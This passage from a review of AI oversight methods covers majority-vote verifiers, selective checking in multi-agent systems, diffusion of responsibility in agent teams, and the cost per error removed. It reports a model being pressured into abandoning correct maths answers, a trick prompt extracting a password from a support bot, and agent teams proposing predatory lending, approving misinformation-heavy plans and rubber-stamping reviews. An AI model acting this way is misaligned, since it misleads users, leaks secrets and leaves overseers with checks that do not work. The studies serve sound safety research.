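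A vote avoids some of this noise because one reviewer's false alarm doesn't decide the outcome. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol had six copies of a model vote on each answer. If fewer than four approved, the generator wrote a new answer and the voting began again.

The tests covered two narrow tasks and used old, small models. In the first, a user pressed GPT-4o-mini to change its correct answer to a mathematics problem, and it ended up wrong 62% of the time. Voting cut this rate to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost. In the second, a trick prompt got a customer-service bot to reveal a password 22% of the time, and voting cut this to 3.2%. Only one of the 137 replies rejected in the second task was acceptable.

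Watts and Sokol also estimate the cost of making errors ten times rarer on the mathematics task. It is about four times the cost of producing one unchecked answer if all wrong answers are equally convincing, and about ten times if some are more convincing than others. They calculate that a failure rate of one in a trillion would cost 109 times as much as an unchecked answer, but this projection is based on 100 answers to one question. A sample that small would probably miss a rare wrong answer that the checkers nearly always accept, and such an answer would make the target unreachable.

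### Which cases to check

A team that can't check every case might check the ones where its agents disagree. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated when this works, using a model in which nine agents vote yes or no. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time. In 10% of cases, all nine rely on the same bad evidence and are wrong much more often. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's decision in about a quarter of the cases.

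| How often bad evidence misleads each agent | No checks | Check close votes | Check at random | Check where the expected gain is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.6% wrong | 7.9% | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| 90% | 11.8% wrong | 10.0% | 9.4% | 6.7% |

When bad evidence misleads each of the nine agents 80% of the time, close votes are the best ones to check. At 90%, checking close votes is worse than checking at random, because the bad evidence often makes all nine agree on the wrong answer. Nearly a quarter of the unanimous votes are then wrong, and the best policy is to check unanimous votes first.

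The verifier also needs different evidence. In the 80% case, if bad evidence always misleads the verifier too, checking every vote leaves 11.8% of decisions wrong, slightly more than checking none.

Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculated their figures exactly from invented votes, so a team can't use them to learn which situation it is in. To find out, the team could check a random sample of cases, including some unanimous ones, and compare how often the majority was wrong at each level of agreement.

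### When each member of a team checks less

In the cases discussed so far, the extra reviewers did their reviews. But in a team of agents, each may leave the checking to another agent, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks. Each task set a business goal against an ethical one. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones. In one example, a bank wanted more profit from its loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it considered this predatory, while a team proposed looking for customers in low-income areas and offering them automatic refinancing.

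In the software teams, a manager divided up the work, and agents needed another agent's approval to finish a task. The reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. In one case, an agent approved a plan that recommended as much misinformation as possible, although it had written a more balanced method itself. The evidence that weak reviews caused the difference comes from reading transcripts, so it doesn't show how much of the difference they explain. The difference also depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and one software task but stayed the same on the other software task.

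*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured the cause more directly. It used the same two software tasks and five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team design. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. In the other task, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation.

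The basic team had one manager and eight coders. On the sepsis task, the share of cases its programs caught was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, but only one point lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Mythos Preview, the teams were less likely than the single agent to test the whole program on real data, to notice harmful results, or to try to fix the ones they noticed.

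The researchers then changed the team in several ways. A safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could edit anyone's files. A safety document was a specification the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The table shows the average gain over the basic team, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught or of misinformation avoided. The last column shows how much of the sepsis gain is explained by the differences in testing, noticing and fixing.

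| Change | Sepsis | News | Sepsis gain explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 | 84% |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 | 74% |
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 | 76% |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 | 6% |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 | 62% |

Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable change. The lead alone had no clear effect on the news task. The group chat's average gain on the sepsis task could be due to chance, and results varied widely between models, from a 54-point gain with Mythos Preview to a slight loss with Claude Opus 4.6. The document hardly changed how often agents tested anything, and seems to have worked by making them more cautious.

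Requiring a reviewer to approve each piece of work did not reliably help. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everyone, then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Reviewers in a team, like coders, can apparently leave responsibility for the overall result to someone else.

Diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis results much better than the news results, where the three behaviours accounted for only 16% of the single agent's advantage. Even the sepsis percentages are uncertain, because another model identified the behaviours from transcripts with access to each run's outcome. The safer teams also did worse on cost, because a program that catches more sepsis cases usually treats more patients who don't have sepsis.

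### What it costs to remove an error

The studies measure cost differently, but most allow a rough comparison. In the table, a cost of 1 is the cost of doing the task once without review. The rows for a single model check are calculated from the approval rates that Watts and Sokol measured.

| Check | Errors before | Errors after | Extra cost per task | Extra cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
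| Verdict from existing tests, one repair (Cuadron and Gupta) | 49% | 41% | 0.2 | 2 |
| One model check, mathematics (Watts and Sokol) | 62% | 32% | 2.2 | 7 |
| Six model checks, mathematics (Watts and Sokol) | 62% | 16% | 5.6 | 12 |
| One model check, password (Watts and Sokol) | 22% | 5% | 2.1 | 12 |
| Six model checks, password (Watts and Sokol) | 22% | 3% | 9.8 | 52 |
| Evidence-backed checks (*Agent-as-a-Verifier*) | 28% | 13% | 9 | 64 |

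By the same measure, the reviewer pipeline in Yang and colleagues' mathematics test cost about 115 single-agent runs for each extra problem solved.

Existing tests are by far the cheapest check, but their cost figure leaves out the work of writing them. That figure also uses the median number of model calls, which understates the cost of chains that needed many repairs. The last row measures time instead of money. The tasks also differ too much in difficulty for a precise ranking of the methods.

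The comparison between one check and six is more reliable because the task and the models stay the same. On the password task, the first check removed 17 percentage points of error for about two extra units of cost. The other five removed two more points for nearly eight more units. Watts and Sokol deliberately chose a setting that left enough errors to count, and a better setting would narrow the difference. Running the checks one at a time and stopping once the vote was decided would save money.

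Ordinary code could have done much of the checking in that task. A few lines would be enough to search each reply for the password and block any that printed it in full, and running them would take almost no computation. A model would then only need to look for disguised leaks, such as a password spelled backwards.

Any check also costs more per error removed as the generator improves. If the trick prompt had worked 2.2% of the time instead of 22%, the single model check would have cost about 89 units for each leak prevented, instead of 12. The check may still be worthwhile when an error does enough harm, as a missed cancer does in breast screening.
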